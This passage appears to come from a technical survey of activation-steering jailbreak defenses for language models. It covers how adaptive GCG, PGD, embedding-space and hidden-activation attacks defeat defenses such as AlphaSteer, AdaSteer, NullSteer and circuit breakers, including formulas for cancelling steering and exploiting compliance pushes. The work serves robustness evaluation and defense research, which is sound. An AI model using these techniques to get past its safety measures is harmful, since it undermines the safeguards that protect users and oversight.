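The fixed vector stopped every ready-made suffix, but an adaptive search run with the vector in place succeeded about a fifth of the time. The vector was strong enough to make the model refuse 96% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so weak steering doesn't explain its failure.

AlphaSteer did better on both measures, and Sheng and colleagues treat the higher final loss as evidence of robustness. They argue that input-dependent steering presents GCG with a more complex geometry, so it converges more slowly. But masked gradients would also slow convergence without making the defense robust. A loss of 1.78 after 200 steps can't show whether the loss would have kept falling.

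The search was also weak on the undefended model, where it did no better than ready-made suffixes. It ran for 200 steps, compared with 500 in the original GCG attack. If the loss is an average over the tokens of the target reply, as is usual, the three final losses correspond to typical probabilities of 28%, 21% and 17% per token. At any of these probabilities, the model would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of producing a full ten-token target. The averages include prompts on which the attack succeeded, but a typical search ended far from its goal on all three systems. AlphaSteer also had the highest loss throughout the run, so part of the final gap may have been there at the start.

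It's also odd that AlphaSteer beat the fixed vector. The regression's target is a probe score of 1 on malicious prompts, where both defenses push equally hard for the same λ. An attacker can reduce AlphaSteer's push but not the fixed vector's, so AlphaSteer should be the easier target. The two may have used different doses, or the attacker's search may have stalled. Gibberish suffixes may also produce activations unlike those of benign text, which would raise the probe's score above 1 and strengthen the steering. The 95.5% would then depend on the attacker using gibberish.

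Sheng and colleagues' other results show that 95.5% isn't the worst case. On the same model, ready-made cipher prompts got past AlphaSteer 37% of the time, about eight times as often as the white-box attack. This resembles the warning sign of a black-box attack beating a white-box one. It may just be because ciphers rewrite the whole request while GCG adds to the end of it, but a white-box attacker can use ciphers too.

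Slightly weaker steering makes AlphaSteer much less effective against some attacks. FlipAttack hides a request by reversing or reordering its characters or words. At the default λ of 0.5, AlphaSteer stopped 99% of the prompts in one variant and 84% in another. At 0.45, it stopped 49% and 18%. Because the dose is λ times the probe's score, lowering that score by a tenth at every steered layer would have the same direct effect as this change in λ. An attacker who started from a FlipAttack prompt and added the probe's score to the loss would only need to reduce the score slightly. This attack would be a much harder test of AlphaSteer than 200 steps of plain GCG.

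### NullSteer's single model

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space idea to the vision-language models that Wang and colleagues used. Its method, NullSteer, also adds λ times a learned matrix applied to the activation. The target for each malicious example is the activation the model has when it refuses that example, so the matrix can push different inputs in different directions and doesn't reduce to one probe. It's still a fixed linear map, so an attacker who has the matrix can differentiate through it exactly.

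One term in the training objective as printed is supposed to suppress the activation changes associated with jailbreaks, but minimizing it makes the steering resemble those changes. A minus sign may be missing. The discrepancy doesn't affect an attacker who has the finished matrix, but it would matter to anyone trying to rebuild the defense from the paper.

The adaptive test covered only MiniGPT-4 and used PGD, with an attacker who knew the steering vectors and coefficients. At a budget of 64/255, jailbreak success fell from 49.1% without a defense to 19.3% with NullSteer. The static attack succeeded against NullSteer 13.58% of the time at that budget, so adapting the attack added about six percentage points. In the same setting, the adaptive attack succeeded against ASTRA 24.55% of the time.

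Under adaptive attack, ASTRA lost the least effectiveness on MiniGPT-4 and nearly failed on Qwen2-VL. Zhu and colleagues report that NullSteer beats ASTRA by up to about two points in static tests on Qwen2-VL, but ASTRA's own static results on that model gave almost no indication of how it would fare against an informed attacker. The NullSteer paper also isn't an independent check on ASTRA, since its static figures for ASTRA match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal.

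### AdaSteer's scaling rule

AdaSteer computes its dose from a straight line. Zhao and colleagues measure an activation's position p along the refusal direction d, counting from the average activation m of harmful requests that the model answers:

p = (h − m)·d
λᵣ = wᵣp + bᵣ

The slope wᵣ is negative, so a prompt farther on the compliant side gets a larger push toward refusal. A second rule of the same form sets a dose λ꜀ for a push toward compliance, based on how harmless the prompt looks. Both doses have upper and lower limits.

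To see what this does to the gradient, ignore the compliance push and consider the layer where the rule reads p. Adding λᵣd changes the position to

p′ = p + λᵣ‖d‖² = (1 + wᵣ‖d‖²)p + bᵣ‖d‖²

Because wᵣ is negative, the factor in front of p is less than 1, so each unit the attacker moves toward compliance gains less than a unit after steering. If the factor is zero, steering cancels the movement completely, and if it's negative, pushing toward compliance produces more refusal. None of this is masking, since the gradient accurately reflects how steering counteracts the attacker's effort.

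Masking comes in at the upper limit. Suppose the factor is zero and the dose reaches its limit when p falls to −80. A prompt at −60 gets no gradient along this direction, and small changes to p achieve nothing. Once p drops below −80, the dose stops growing and every further unit counts in full. A search that follows the local gradient has no reason to cross the flat stretch, though an attacker who has read the formula could aim for the far side directly. (These numbers are invented, and whether the real factor is near zero depends on the fitted slope and the length of d.)

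An attacker may find it easier to exploit the compliance push. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer steered AutoDAN jailbreaks with an average strength of 0.22 toward refusal and 0.03 toward compliance, while harmless questions from XSTest received 0.08 and 0.32. The compliance push helps honest users. With it, AdaSteer complied with 97.85% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 94.40% for the undefended model, and without it the rate fell to about 74%. But if an attacker made a harmful request look as harmless as an XSTest question, AdaSteer would push the model toward answering it. The rule that sets the compliance strength, λ꜀, is smooth between its limits, so a gradient search could find such a request.

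These are predictions from the formulas, since Zhao and colleagues ran only static attacks. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* broke AdaSteer, but its attack edits activations instead of the prompt.

### Telling masking from robustness

A tester should first show that the attack works on the undefended model. PGD did on Qwen2-VL, with a success rate of 67% to 76%. In the AlphaSteer test, GCG's success rate on the undefended model was 42.5%, which is a weak basis for any claim about the defended model.

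Next, the tester can use the gradient before each step to predict how much a small change to the prompt or image will lower the loss, then run the model to measure the actual change. If the predictions are good without the defense and poor with it, the defense is masking the gradient. Predictions for text are rough even on an undefended model, so the difference in accuracy with and without the defense matters more than the accuracy in either case.

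Plotting the loss around an input can reveal the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for an image classifier whose designers had reported strong results. The loss surface was spiky. Turning off the defense's randomness smoothed it considerably but left a large local minimum where a search could get stuck. The paper argues that this plot and one other existing test would have shown that the original evaluation was untrustworthy.

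A more direct test is to replace the suspect operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, or add the gate's score to the loss, and repeat the attack. If the success rate jumps, the operation had been hiding attacks. If nothing changes, the tester can run the search for longer and restart it from different points, including jailbreaks that already work on the undefended model. It may also help to find an attack at a low dose, then raise the dose in small steps and repair the attack each time. If the attack still works at the full dose but a search started at that dose fails, the defense had made the attack hard to find but hadn't blocked it.

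The tester should also try every successful attack in the other settings, for example by using small-budget images in the large-budget test and cipher prompts in the white-box test. This takes almost no extra work, and it would have settled the question about Qwen2-VL's toxicity scores.

Defenses can pass such checks. In the 2018 study, a classifier trained on adversarial examples still labeled 47% of images correctly under attack, and its designers had themselves tested for all five warning signs. Passing these checks removes the simplest explanation for a failed search, though it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

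Other teams have done little adaptive re-testing of steering defenses. A brief search found no independent adaptive re-test of ASTRA, AlphaSteer or NullSteer, so the success rates for adaptive attacks on all three come from the teams that designed the defenses. *PatchBench* (2026) re-implements AlphaSteer and AdaSteer to measure the side effects of editing activations, so outsiders can evidently rebuild those two defenses.

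## Attacks on embeddings and hidden states as worst-case tests

GCG may fail against a steered model because the defense works or because searching over tokens is difficult. A tester can remove that difficulty by letting the attacker optimize the embeddings that enter the first layer instead of tokens. A still stronger attacker edits the activations inside the model. Both attacks serve mainly as worst-case tests.

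### Optimizing embeddings directly

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, describe the embedding-space attack. The attacker leaves the model's weights alone and appends a few extra vectors, e, to the embeddings of a harmful request. Each step moves every number in e by a fixed amount, in whichever direction makes a target reply more likely:

e ← e − η·sign(∇L(e))

L is the same kind of loss GCG uses, η is the step size, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. The vectors can move any distance and don't have to match real tokens.

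A suffix of n real tokens is also a list of n vectors, copied from the model's embedding table. Every token suffix is therefore one point in the space that this attack searches, so

lowest loss over all lists of n vectors ≤ lowest loss over all suffixes of n tokens

Gradients also work better in an embedding attack than in GCG, because the attack can take small steps, over which the gradient is accurate. With 20 extra vectors of 4,096 entries each, the attack adjusts 81,920 numbers at once.

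Schwinn and colleagues optimized vectors separately for each request on four open models. The attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests when any reply produced during the search could count. Vectors optimized on half of the requests also worked on nearly all the others. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, which is a lenient test.

The inequality applies to the best attack that exists. A poor search can miss that attack, as happened in the best-known use of this test.

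### The circuit-breaker episode

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned models so that harmful text no longer produced its usual activations. If h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the fine-tuned model's, the loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

This loss reaches zero once the two activations are perpendicular. On ordinary text, a second loss keeps h_new close to h_old. A model trained this way tends to lapse into nonsense when it starts a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues called the method attack-agnostic because they argued that producing harmful text requires the same internal representation whatever the prompt. Their argument is close to the premise that compliance requires activations that look harmful.

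They tested the idea with text attacks, an embedding attack and an attack that edits activations. The table shows success rates before and after the training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Embeddings | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Activation edits | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |

In the Mistral column, the black-box attack PAIR beat the white-box embedding attack. This is a familiar sign of a weak embedding search, though not a conclusive one.

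Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, confirmed this with three changes to the attack. They switched to the signed update above because the original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size. They started the search from an ordinary sentence instead of a row of repeated letters, because the models tended to keep repeating the letters after agreeing to the request. They also collected 20 replies per request during the search and counted the attack as a success if any reply was harmful.

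| Embedding attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original result, since the last row gives the attacker 20 chances per request. An attacker who can read the replies would use those chances, though. The judge is also more likely to make a mistake when there are more replies, so Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies by hand for each model. They found one false positive, on a request where other replies were harmful.

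Bailey and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They optimized one set of 16 vectors on a collection of harmful requests and tested it on new ones, using the StrongREJECT judge, which rates how useful the whole answer is. The vectors broke the Llama circuit-breaker model 95% of the time. They attribute this to targeting a long harmful answer instead of a short agreeable opening. This is plausible because circuit breakers may let a model agree and then garble what follows, and an attack optimized only for the opening doesn't penalize the garbling.

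The same vectors also evaded many detectors fitted to the circuit-breaker model, although the loss had no term for evasion. Bailey and colleagues suggest that circuit-breaker training had built an implicit harmfulness detector into the model, and that the attack worked by evading it.

The test is less useful for comparing circuit breakers with other models, because at full strength Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three ordinary chat models. Circuit-breaker training did make many text attacks harder, but the embedding result correctly indicated that the models were still vulnerable. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with text alone.

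### Contrastive training and the choice of judge

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that circuit breakers push harmful activations away from where they used to be without saying where they should go. Their own training gives them a destination. For a harmful example, the loss is

max(0, d(h_new, m) − d(h_new, h_old) + margin)

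where d is a distance and m is the average of the new harmful activations. The loss is zero only if the activation is closer to m than to its old position by at least the margin. A matching loss keeps benign activations near their old positions and away from m. One version adds adversarial training, in which a small attack network inside the model learns to produce harmful answers and the defense then trains on the activations it finds.

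The team attacked Llama 3 8B with embeddings, using 41 harmful requests and six attack settings, and kept the most harmful result for each request. Two judges scored the replies:

| Defense | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend, a related method | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Contrastive training | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Contrastive and adversarial training | 75.6% | 4.9% |

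The last defense looks excellent under StrongREJECT but poor under HarmBench. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge's verdict often depends on the first few words of a response, even if the rest is incoherent. If so, most of these attacks got the model to agree to the request without giving a usable answer.

That favors StrongREJECT as a measure of harm, but it doesn't settle how robust the defense is. The attack was a variant of the one Zou and colleagues used, which aims for an agreeable opening. Bailey and colleagues' attack aimed for a long, coherent answer, which is the part that fails here. On circuit breakers, aiming for an agreeable opening scored 29.3% under StrongREJECT and aiming for a long, coherent answer scored 95%, though the requests and other details differed. Changing the aim in the same way here might raise the 4.9% considerably.

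The sample is also small. The 4.9% is 2 successes in 41, and the 12.2% without adversarial training is 5 in 41, so the difference could easily be chance. Which defense looked stronger also depended on the attack settings. Under StrongREJECT, attacks with one setting succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while attacks with another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues warn that more settings and attempts might produce high success rates.

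### LIRA's limit on the attacker

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) trains a model to change how it represents the request instead of the answer. The method, LIRA, teaches the model to process a disguised harmful request as if it were the plain version, which it already refuses. An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the first third of the model's layers to represent harmful requests in new ways that get past the defense and training the middle third to neutralize them.

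Their embedding attack optimizes the vectors of the request itself. Without restrictions, it almost always succeeded against every method they tried, including their own. The successful vectors had nearly the same length and direction as the original ones, so the limit they first considered, on how far the vectors could move, would have barely restricted the attack. Image attacks usually use this kind of limit. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a harmful answer can be very close to a refused prompt in embedding space.

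Easley and Farquhar instead set every gradient entry below a small cutoff to zero. They also varied the share of embedding dimensions under the attacker's control, from 1/32 to all of them, but it was the cutoff that they found essential. With the cutoff in place and every dimension under attack, the success rates were:

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
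| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

AdLIRA clearly did best under these rules. On Gemma, it stopped more attacks when every dimension was exposed than the other defenses did when only 1/32 of the dimensions were.

Easley and Farquhar interpret the cutoff as a limit on how finely the attacker can set each number, but this is questionable. In practice, the cutoff restricts how the search moves, not which inputs the attacker can submit. A defense that made the gradients smaller would look better under the cutoff even if an attacker without the cutoff could beat it just as easily. This resembles gradient masking, except that the obstacle to the search comes from the tester's cutoff. A tester could check for this by comparing gradient sizes across the defended models, or could limit the precision of the finished vectors instead.

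AdLIRA did much better against real tokens. A gradient attack that converts its vectors to the nearest tokens succeeded 1.5% of the time on Gemma with AdLIRA, compared with 57.1% on the ordinary model. A model can therefore fail an embedding test while resisting at least one token attack well. This result doesn't show whether such a model would also resist the stronger text attacks that beat circuit breakers.

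### Editing hidden activations

An attacker who can edit hidden activations doesn't need to find an input that produces them. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, tested a simple attack of this kind called Activation Steering Attack. It scales random noise to match the mean and spread of one layer's activation, then adds the noise to that layer while the model generates its reply. They ran 100 harmful requests on each model and repeated the attack at every layer.

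On Llama 3.1 8B, adding noise at the most vulnerable layer raised the share of unsafe replies from 18% to 42%. The success rate is 92% if an attack counts as successful when noise at *any* layer produces an unsafe reply. This second measure allows about 32 attempts per request, and the judge agreed with human labels only 79% of the time in a separate check. If the judge wrongly flagged 8% of safe replies and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 32 safe replies 93% of the time. Its errors are probably not independent, but the single-layer figure is still more trustworthy. That figure also depends on the random draw, and a different draw gave 65%.

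Gu and colleagues use fairly large perturbations, though they describe them as minor. They scale the noise to be as long as the activation itself. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding it turns the activation by roughly 45 degrees. The experiment shows that refusal is easy to disrupt with a large random edit, but it doesn't show that a very small one would be enough.

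A version that follows the gradient toward a harmful reply reached an 82% success rate at the worst layer. Gu and colleagues also trained models to withstand the noise. This lowered the success rate at most layers, but the most vulnerable layer moved, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in a Qwen model. Protecting only the layer that looks weakest may therefore leave the model vulnerable at another layer.

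*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* describes a more careful attack that computes no gradients. It starts with linear probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts. This contrast is misleading because the prompts differ in topic as well as in whether the model will comply. The attacker therefore steers the model with the probes, has a judge label the replies, adds the labeled activations to the training data and refits the probes, repeating these steps 20 times.

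The paper tested 12 models that other teams had hardened against jailbreaks. The average harmfulness score, over 200 requests and three judges, was 70%. The three judges scored the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model at 70%, 83% and 91%. Zou and colleagues had reported an 8.7% success rate for activation edits on that model, so the original test had again been too weak.

The most resistant model had been trained to withstand attackers who tamper with its weights, but attacks on it still scored between 24% and 50%. Another model, R2D2, did well partly because it was generally unhelpful and often refused even harmless requests. After the attacker filtered those requests out of the training data and made other adjustments, attacks on R2D2 scored between 74% and 87%.

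All 12 models rely on training, and none uses steering at run time. AdaSteer is not among them, and the paper doesn't cite it. So these results don't show that the attack broke AdaSteer, contrary to the earlier mentions of this attack.

### Why this attacker could remove the steering

The formula for the attack does suggest how it would fare against steering. Let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, with a higher score w·h meaning that the model is more likely to comply. (The probe's constant term is left out here.) The attacker raises the score to a target s:

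h′ = h + (s − w·h)w

Now suppose a defender has already added αr. The attacker's edit starts from h + αr and gives

h″ = h′ + α(r − (w·r)w)

The term in brackets is the part of r perpendicular to w, which doesn't affect the probe's score. Only this part of the defender's vector remains after the attacker's edit, because the edit cancels any change the vector made to the score, however strong the steering. For example, if a request scores −3 and the steering lowers it to −8, the attacker adds 12 instead of 7, and the score ends at 4 either way. The same reasoning applies when the steering strength varies with the input, as in AdaSteer, provided that the attacker's edit comes after the defender's.

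The paper also notes that such an edit amounts to a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a trained model. The edit removes one component of the activation, which is a simple matrix operation, and then adds a constant. Because the edit is equivalent to an adapter, the attack applies it to every token instead of only the reply, which raised the average score by about 15 percentage points.

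Defensive steering is an adapter in the same sense. The paper assumes an attacker who can read and change the output of every attention and feed-forward module while the model runs. Such an attacker normally also controls the software that applies the steering, so they could usually leave it out.

The main exception is a hosted service that lets customers add their own steering on top of the operator's. These customers can't delete the operator's vector, but they may be able to cancel it. The operator could protect against this by applying its own steering last or by limiting which edits it accepts.

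A defense built into the weights has no separate step for an attacker to skip, so activation edits are a more meaningful test of it than of a steering defense. They can show whether training removed the model's ability to give harmful answers or only made that ability harder to reach. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so we already know the ability remains.

### Who can attack embeddings?

The argument against embedding tests is that almost no service accepts embeddings as input. Zou and colleagues call the threat unrealistically strong for language models, and Schwinn and Geisler agree about proprietary models.

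Schwinn and colleagues argue that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack its embeddings, so testing it only with text underestimates the risk. In their experiments on Llama 2, embedding attacks worked at least as well as fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training, and took less computing power. Their argument is a good reason to test hardened weights with embedding attacks, but a weaker reason to test steering that way, because anyone who has the weights can switch steering off. An attacker can also avoid hardened weights by using the original model if it is still available, as it is for the Llama and Mistral models that Zou and colleagues hardened.

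Image inputs are the most realistic case for steering, because an outside user can supply an image while the operator keeps the defense on. The attacker is still limited to vectors that some image can produce, and needs a copy of the model to compute the gradient.

Zou and colleagues ran a white-box image attack on 133 harmful requests. It succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% after circuit-breaker training. Like their embedding attack, it only tried to make the model begin its response by agreeing to the request. Other researchers improved the embedding attack and succeeded more often, so the 14.3% needs to be retested with a similarly improved image attack before anyone relies on it.

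### What passing and failing mean

A defense that fails an unrestricted embedding test does not stop every possible input. It may still be useful against text attacks, and the failure alone is weak evidence of how hard those attacks would be. A more informative measure is how many more steps or extra vectors the embedding attack needs than it does on the undefended model.

In principle, passing would be more impressive, because if no list of 20 vectors could get a harmful answer to a request, no 20-token suffix could either. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such list exists, and defenses have usually passed because the attack was weak. Schwinn and Geisler therefore recommend the test as a sanity check and advise caution in reporting high robustness against unrestricted continuous attacks. A pass is more credible if the attack succeeds nearly every time on the undefended model, is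 optimized for a complete answer and is run with several settings. Even then, the result covers only attacks that append something to the request, not ciphers or rewordings.

Steering defenses have barely been tested against attacks on embeddings and hidden states. ASTRA and NullSteer came closest, when their designers ran adaptive image attacks on them, and ASTRA nearly failed on one of its three models. In the evaluations of CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and CounterSteer covered so far, the attacker could only supply text, though other researchers may have run embedding attacks on these defenses.

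A fixed steering vector would probably fail against an embedding attack, since it only adds a bias term and ordinary models fail. The test would still help explain some puzzling results. For example, AlphaSteer's GCG search stopped at a high loss after 200 steps, and an embedding attack on the same steered model could show whether much lower losses exist.

CounterSteer would be particularly useful to test this way because GCG succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, even with the exact steering vector. A tester could replace the suffix in the retrieved document with vectors that need not match real tokens, and optimize them to produce the reasoning and tool call seen in real compromises. If that attack quickly succeeded, GCG's low success rate would be due in large part to the difficulty of finding the right tokens. If it worked on the undefended agent but kept failing with the steering on, there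 would be much stronger evidence that CounterSteer is robust than there is now.

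## How to read a robustness claim by the attacker it assumes

A published success rate describes one attack by one kind of attacker. Readers usually want to infer more, such as how a better-informed attacker would do or which of two defenses is safer, but the published numbers support only some of these inferences.

### What a success or a failure implies

Let S be the highest success rate that any attack open to a given attacker could reach. An attacker who gains knowledge or control can still run every attack that was open to them before, so

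S(weaker attacker) ≤ S(stronger attacker)

An experiment measures only one attack, so apart from sampling error and judging mistakes, its success rate can't exceed S, the highest rate the assumed attacker could achieve. If a weak attack succeeds, every stronger attacker could do at least as well on the same requests. But a failed attack doesn't limit what an attacker could achieve, because a better attack may exist at the same level of access.

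For example, the wording search succeeded against CounterSteer in 13 of 18 parameter-manipulation cases. The 95% Wilson interval for that success rate starts at 49%, so an attacker with the exact vector should succeed in about half of such cases or more.

An attack designed without knowledge of the defense can set a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. In a June 2026 preprint listed by MCML, a Munich research center, Limbach and colleagues present an automated black-box attack that did considerably better than earlier methods against a circuit-breaker model with an added detector. They hadn't tailored it to either defense, so an attacker who did could expect to do at least as well.

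The table applies this reasoning to the six levels of access.

| Attacker's access | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Every better-equipped attacker can do at least as well | Other wordings, more tries, or an attack aimed at a known component |
| The method | Secrecy about the vector doesn't protect the defense | A gradient search on a copy |
| A rebuilt copy | The attacker doesn't need the deployed vector | Whether the copy was inaccurate or the search was weak |
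| The exact vector, dose and threshold | Text can beat the defense as deployed | A better search, including a simple one over wordings |
| Input embeddings | Some continuous input works, though real tokens may not reach it | A better optimizer or a different target |
| Hidden activations | The model can still produce the harmful answer | A different edit, layer or strength |

Even when a strong attack with a large budget fails, the failure is evidence mainly about attacks of that kind.

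### Tests on fixed attack families

Many designers test a defense on several well-known families of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer this way, and the main results for a newer defense, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), also come from such a test. Earlier steering methods learn from known jailbreaks and may miss new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* addresses this weakness by simulating jailbroken activations during training instead of collecting jailbreak prompts.

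Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support*, a third-party summary of the paper, describes two alternating steps. The attack step starts with activations from harmful requests that the model refuses. It adds vectors that strongly change the model's later activations and that the current defense handles badly. The defense step trains a small network f to give high values to refusal activations. When the model runs, the defense moves each activation uphill on f in several small steps:

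h ← h + η∇f(h)

Here η is the step size and ∇f is the slope of f. Training keeps the slope near zero around benign activations, so steering should barely move the activations of ordinary prompts. This is input-scaled steering in which both the strength and direction depend on the input.

Across three models and six jailbreak families, the paper's abstract gives success rates mostly below 5%. The averages that Papernotes lists are StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer:

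| Model | No defense | Circuit breakers | AlphaSteer | *Steering Beyond the Support* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.93 | 3.85 | 5.38 | 4.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.72 | 5.42 | 5.86 | 5.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.27 | 5.70 | 4.48 | 4.46 |

The three defenses score within two points of each other on every model. Circuit breakers score best on Llama, yet the adaptive text attack of Nasr and colleagues beat them 100% of the time. A high score on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a defense would withstand informed attackers. The new method has a clearer advantage in utility. It wrongly refused 16% to 23% of harmless borderline questions, while circuit breakers refused 83.3% on Mistral.

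Results on fixed attack families also depend on which families the defense was trained on. When the team trained AlphaSteer on only some of them, its scores on Mistral were between 1.8 and 8.4 for those families but above 30 for the others. A low average can therefore reflect overlap between the training and test attacks.

According to the same summary, the team also ran two attacks aimed at its defense on Mistral. GCG run against the defended model scored 12.55, and a version that also tried to flatten f, which would switch the steering off, scored 15.54. Standard attacks scored 7.10 on the defended model and 63.34 on the undefended one. The attacks aimed at the defense therefore scored roughly twice as high as standard attacks, but still far below the undefended level.

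Both attacks used GCG, so 15.54 is again a lower bound. The designers concede that ciphers may produce activations that their simulation can't. AlphaSteer was also weak against ciphers.

### How published steering defenses were tested

The next table lists the most informative attack on each steering defense, with a second row where a different attacker leads to a different conclusion. The last column gives the attack's success rate with the defense on, followed in parentheses by the rate without it, if the test measured that.

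| Defense | What the attacker knew | Optimized through the defense? | Budget, test set and judge | Who ran it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Nothing | No attack aimed at CAST | Four existing jailbreak methods, one model | Team with a rival defense | 35.5% (43.0%) |
| AdaSteer | Nothing | No | Seven existing jailbreak methods | Designers | 8.1% |
| JBShield | Vectors, thresholds, calibration data | Yes for the detector, no for the mitigation | Up to 600 GCG steps, 100 requests, automated judge | Team with a rival defense | 47 of 100 past the detector, 27 with mitigation |
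| ASTRA | Model, vector, dose | Yes | 30 PGD images, 110 requests, HarmBench classifier | Designers | 14–69% (45–76%) |
| AlphaSteer | Everything | Yes | 200 GCG steps, GPT-4o | Designers | 4.5% (42.5%) |
| NullSteer | Vectors and coefficients | Yes | PGD at one image budget, one model | Designers | 19.3% (49.1%) |
| CounterSteer, tool hijack | Exact vector and dose | Yes | 500 GCG steps, 52 cases, rule-based checker | Designer | 2 of 52 (22 of 52) |
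| CounterSteer, parameter manipulation | Outputs only | Yes, by trial and error | 24 wordings, 18 cases, rule-based checker | Designer | 13 of 18 (18 of 18) |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | Nothing | No | Six jailbreak families, StrongREJECT | Designers | Score of 7.1 (63.3) on Mistral |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | The steering network | Yes | GCG, one model, StrongREJECT | Designers | Score of 15.5 (63.3) |

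Some related defenses don't fit neatly into the table. RTV is a detector, and its designers' own informed attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. Chua and colleagues tested their retrained model only on four existing jailbreak methods. GAPS and Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering aim to make ordinary text less toxic, so their results provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

The defenses' own designers ran most of these tests, and JBShield shows how much that can matter. Its designers' adaptive GCG attack never succeeded on the model where Derya and Sunar's attack worked on nearly half of the requests. But Derya and Sunar were proposing a replacement for JBShield, just as Chua and colleagues were proposing an alternative to CAST. Rivals have good reason to attack hard but less reason to tune the other team's defense well. A failed attack is more convincing when the attacker wanted it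 to succeed, while a successful one is convincing whoever runs it, provided that the defense was set up properly.

The table can't rank the defenses, because the models, requests, judges and attacks all differ. A fair comparison would run the same attack against each one. Russinovich did this with the search over 24 wordings for parameter manipulation:

| Defense | How it works | Cases cracked | Success per attempt |
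|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off retrieved text in the prompt | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | Removes parts of the model's stored state | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | Subtracts a fixed vector | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | Fine-tunes the model | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

Even this comparison isn't neutral, because the wordings came largely from the variations that Russinovich had used to fit CounterSteer. That probably helps CounterSteer against the two defenses above it. SecAlign's training had also covered those families.

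Rankings from static tests can also change once the attacker adapts. PromptGuard-2, a text filter, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injections on gpt-oss-20b from 48.3% to 20.5%, but it did little better than no defense against AutoDojo's iterative rewriting. Russinovich points out that the activation-based defenses closest to CounterSteer had not reported any tests on agents against an attacker who knew about the defense.

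### When harmless steering helps the attacker

The attacks so far try to overcome steering that protects the model. Developers also steer models for other reasons, such as reducing needless refusals, and this can make attacks easier even if the attacker doesn't know about the steering.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two such vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One made the models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON. Both vectors came from harmless examples. The attacker could only send prompts and read replies, and a HarmBench classifier judged the results.

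Even plain harmful requests succeeded more often. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised their success rate from 2% to 38.5% of 400 requests. Its benefit was to reduce refusals of harmless prompts from 2 in 100 to zero. On Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

Automated jailbreaks gained too. The table shows results on Llama 2 7B for three methods that revise a prompt according to the model's replies.

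| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

In a test of only 50 requests, the JSON vector gave PAIR two extra successes and TAP three, which could easily be chance. The CoP results are much more reliable. Its success rate on Gemma 7B reached 93.5% with the compliance vector and 90.3% with the JSON vector.

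The compliance result is not very surprising, because Xiong and colleagues built that vector by reversing a refusal vector made with CAST's method, so it pushes against refusal. The JSON result is more worrying, because a developer would have no obvious reason to run a safety test on a formatting vector. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal would normally begin. A reply that opens as structured data may skip the usual refusal.

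Goyal and Daumé (2026) show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a basic safety check can miss the problem. They used five steering methods to reduce needless refusals in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To protect safety, they fitted the vectors on data that included examples of the model refusing harmful requests. They then combined 25 existing jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 tests, and scored the replies with Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content.

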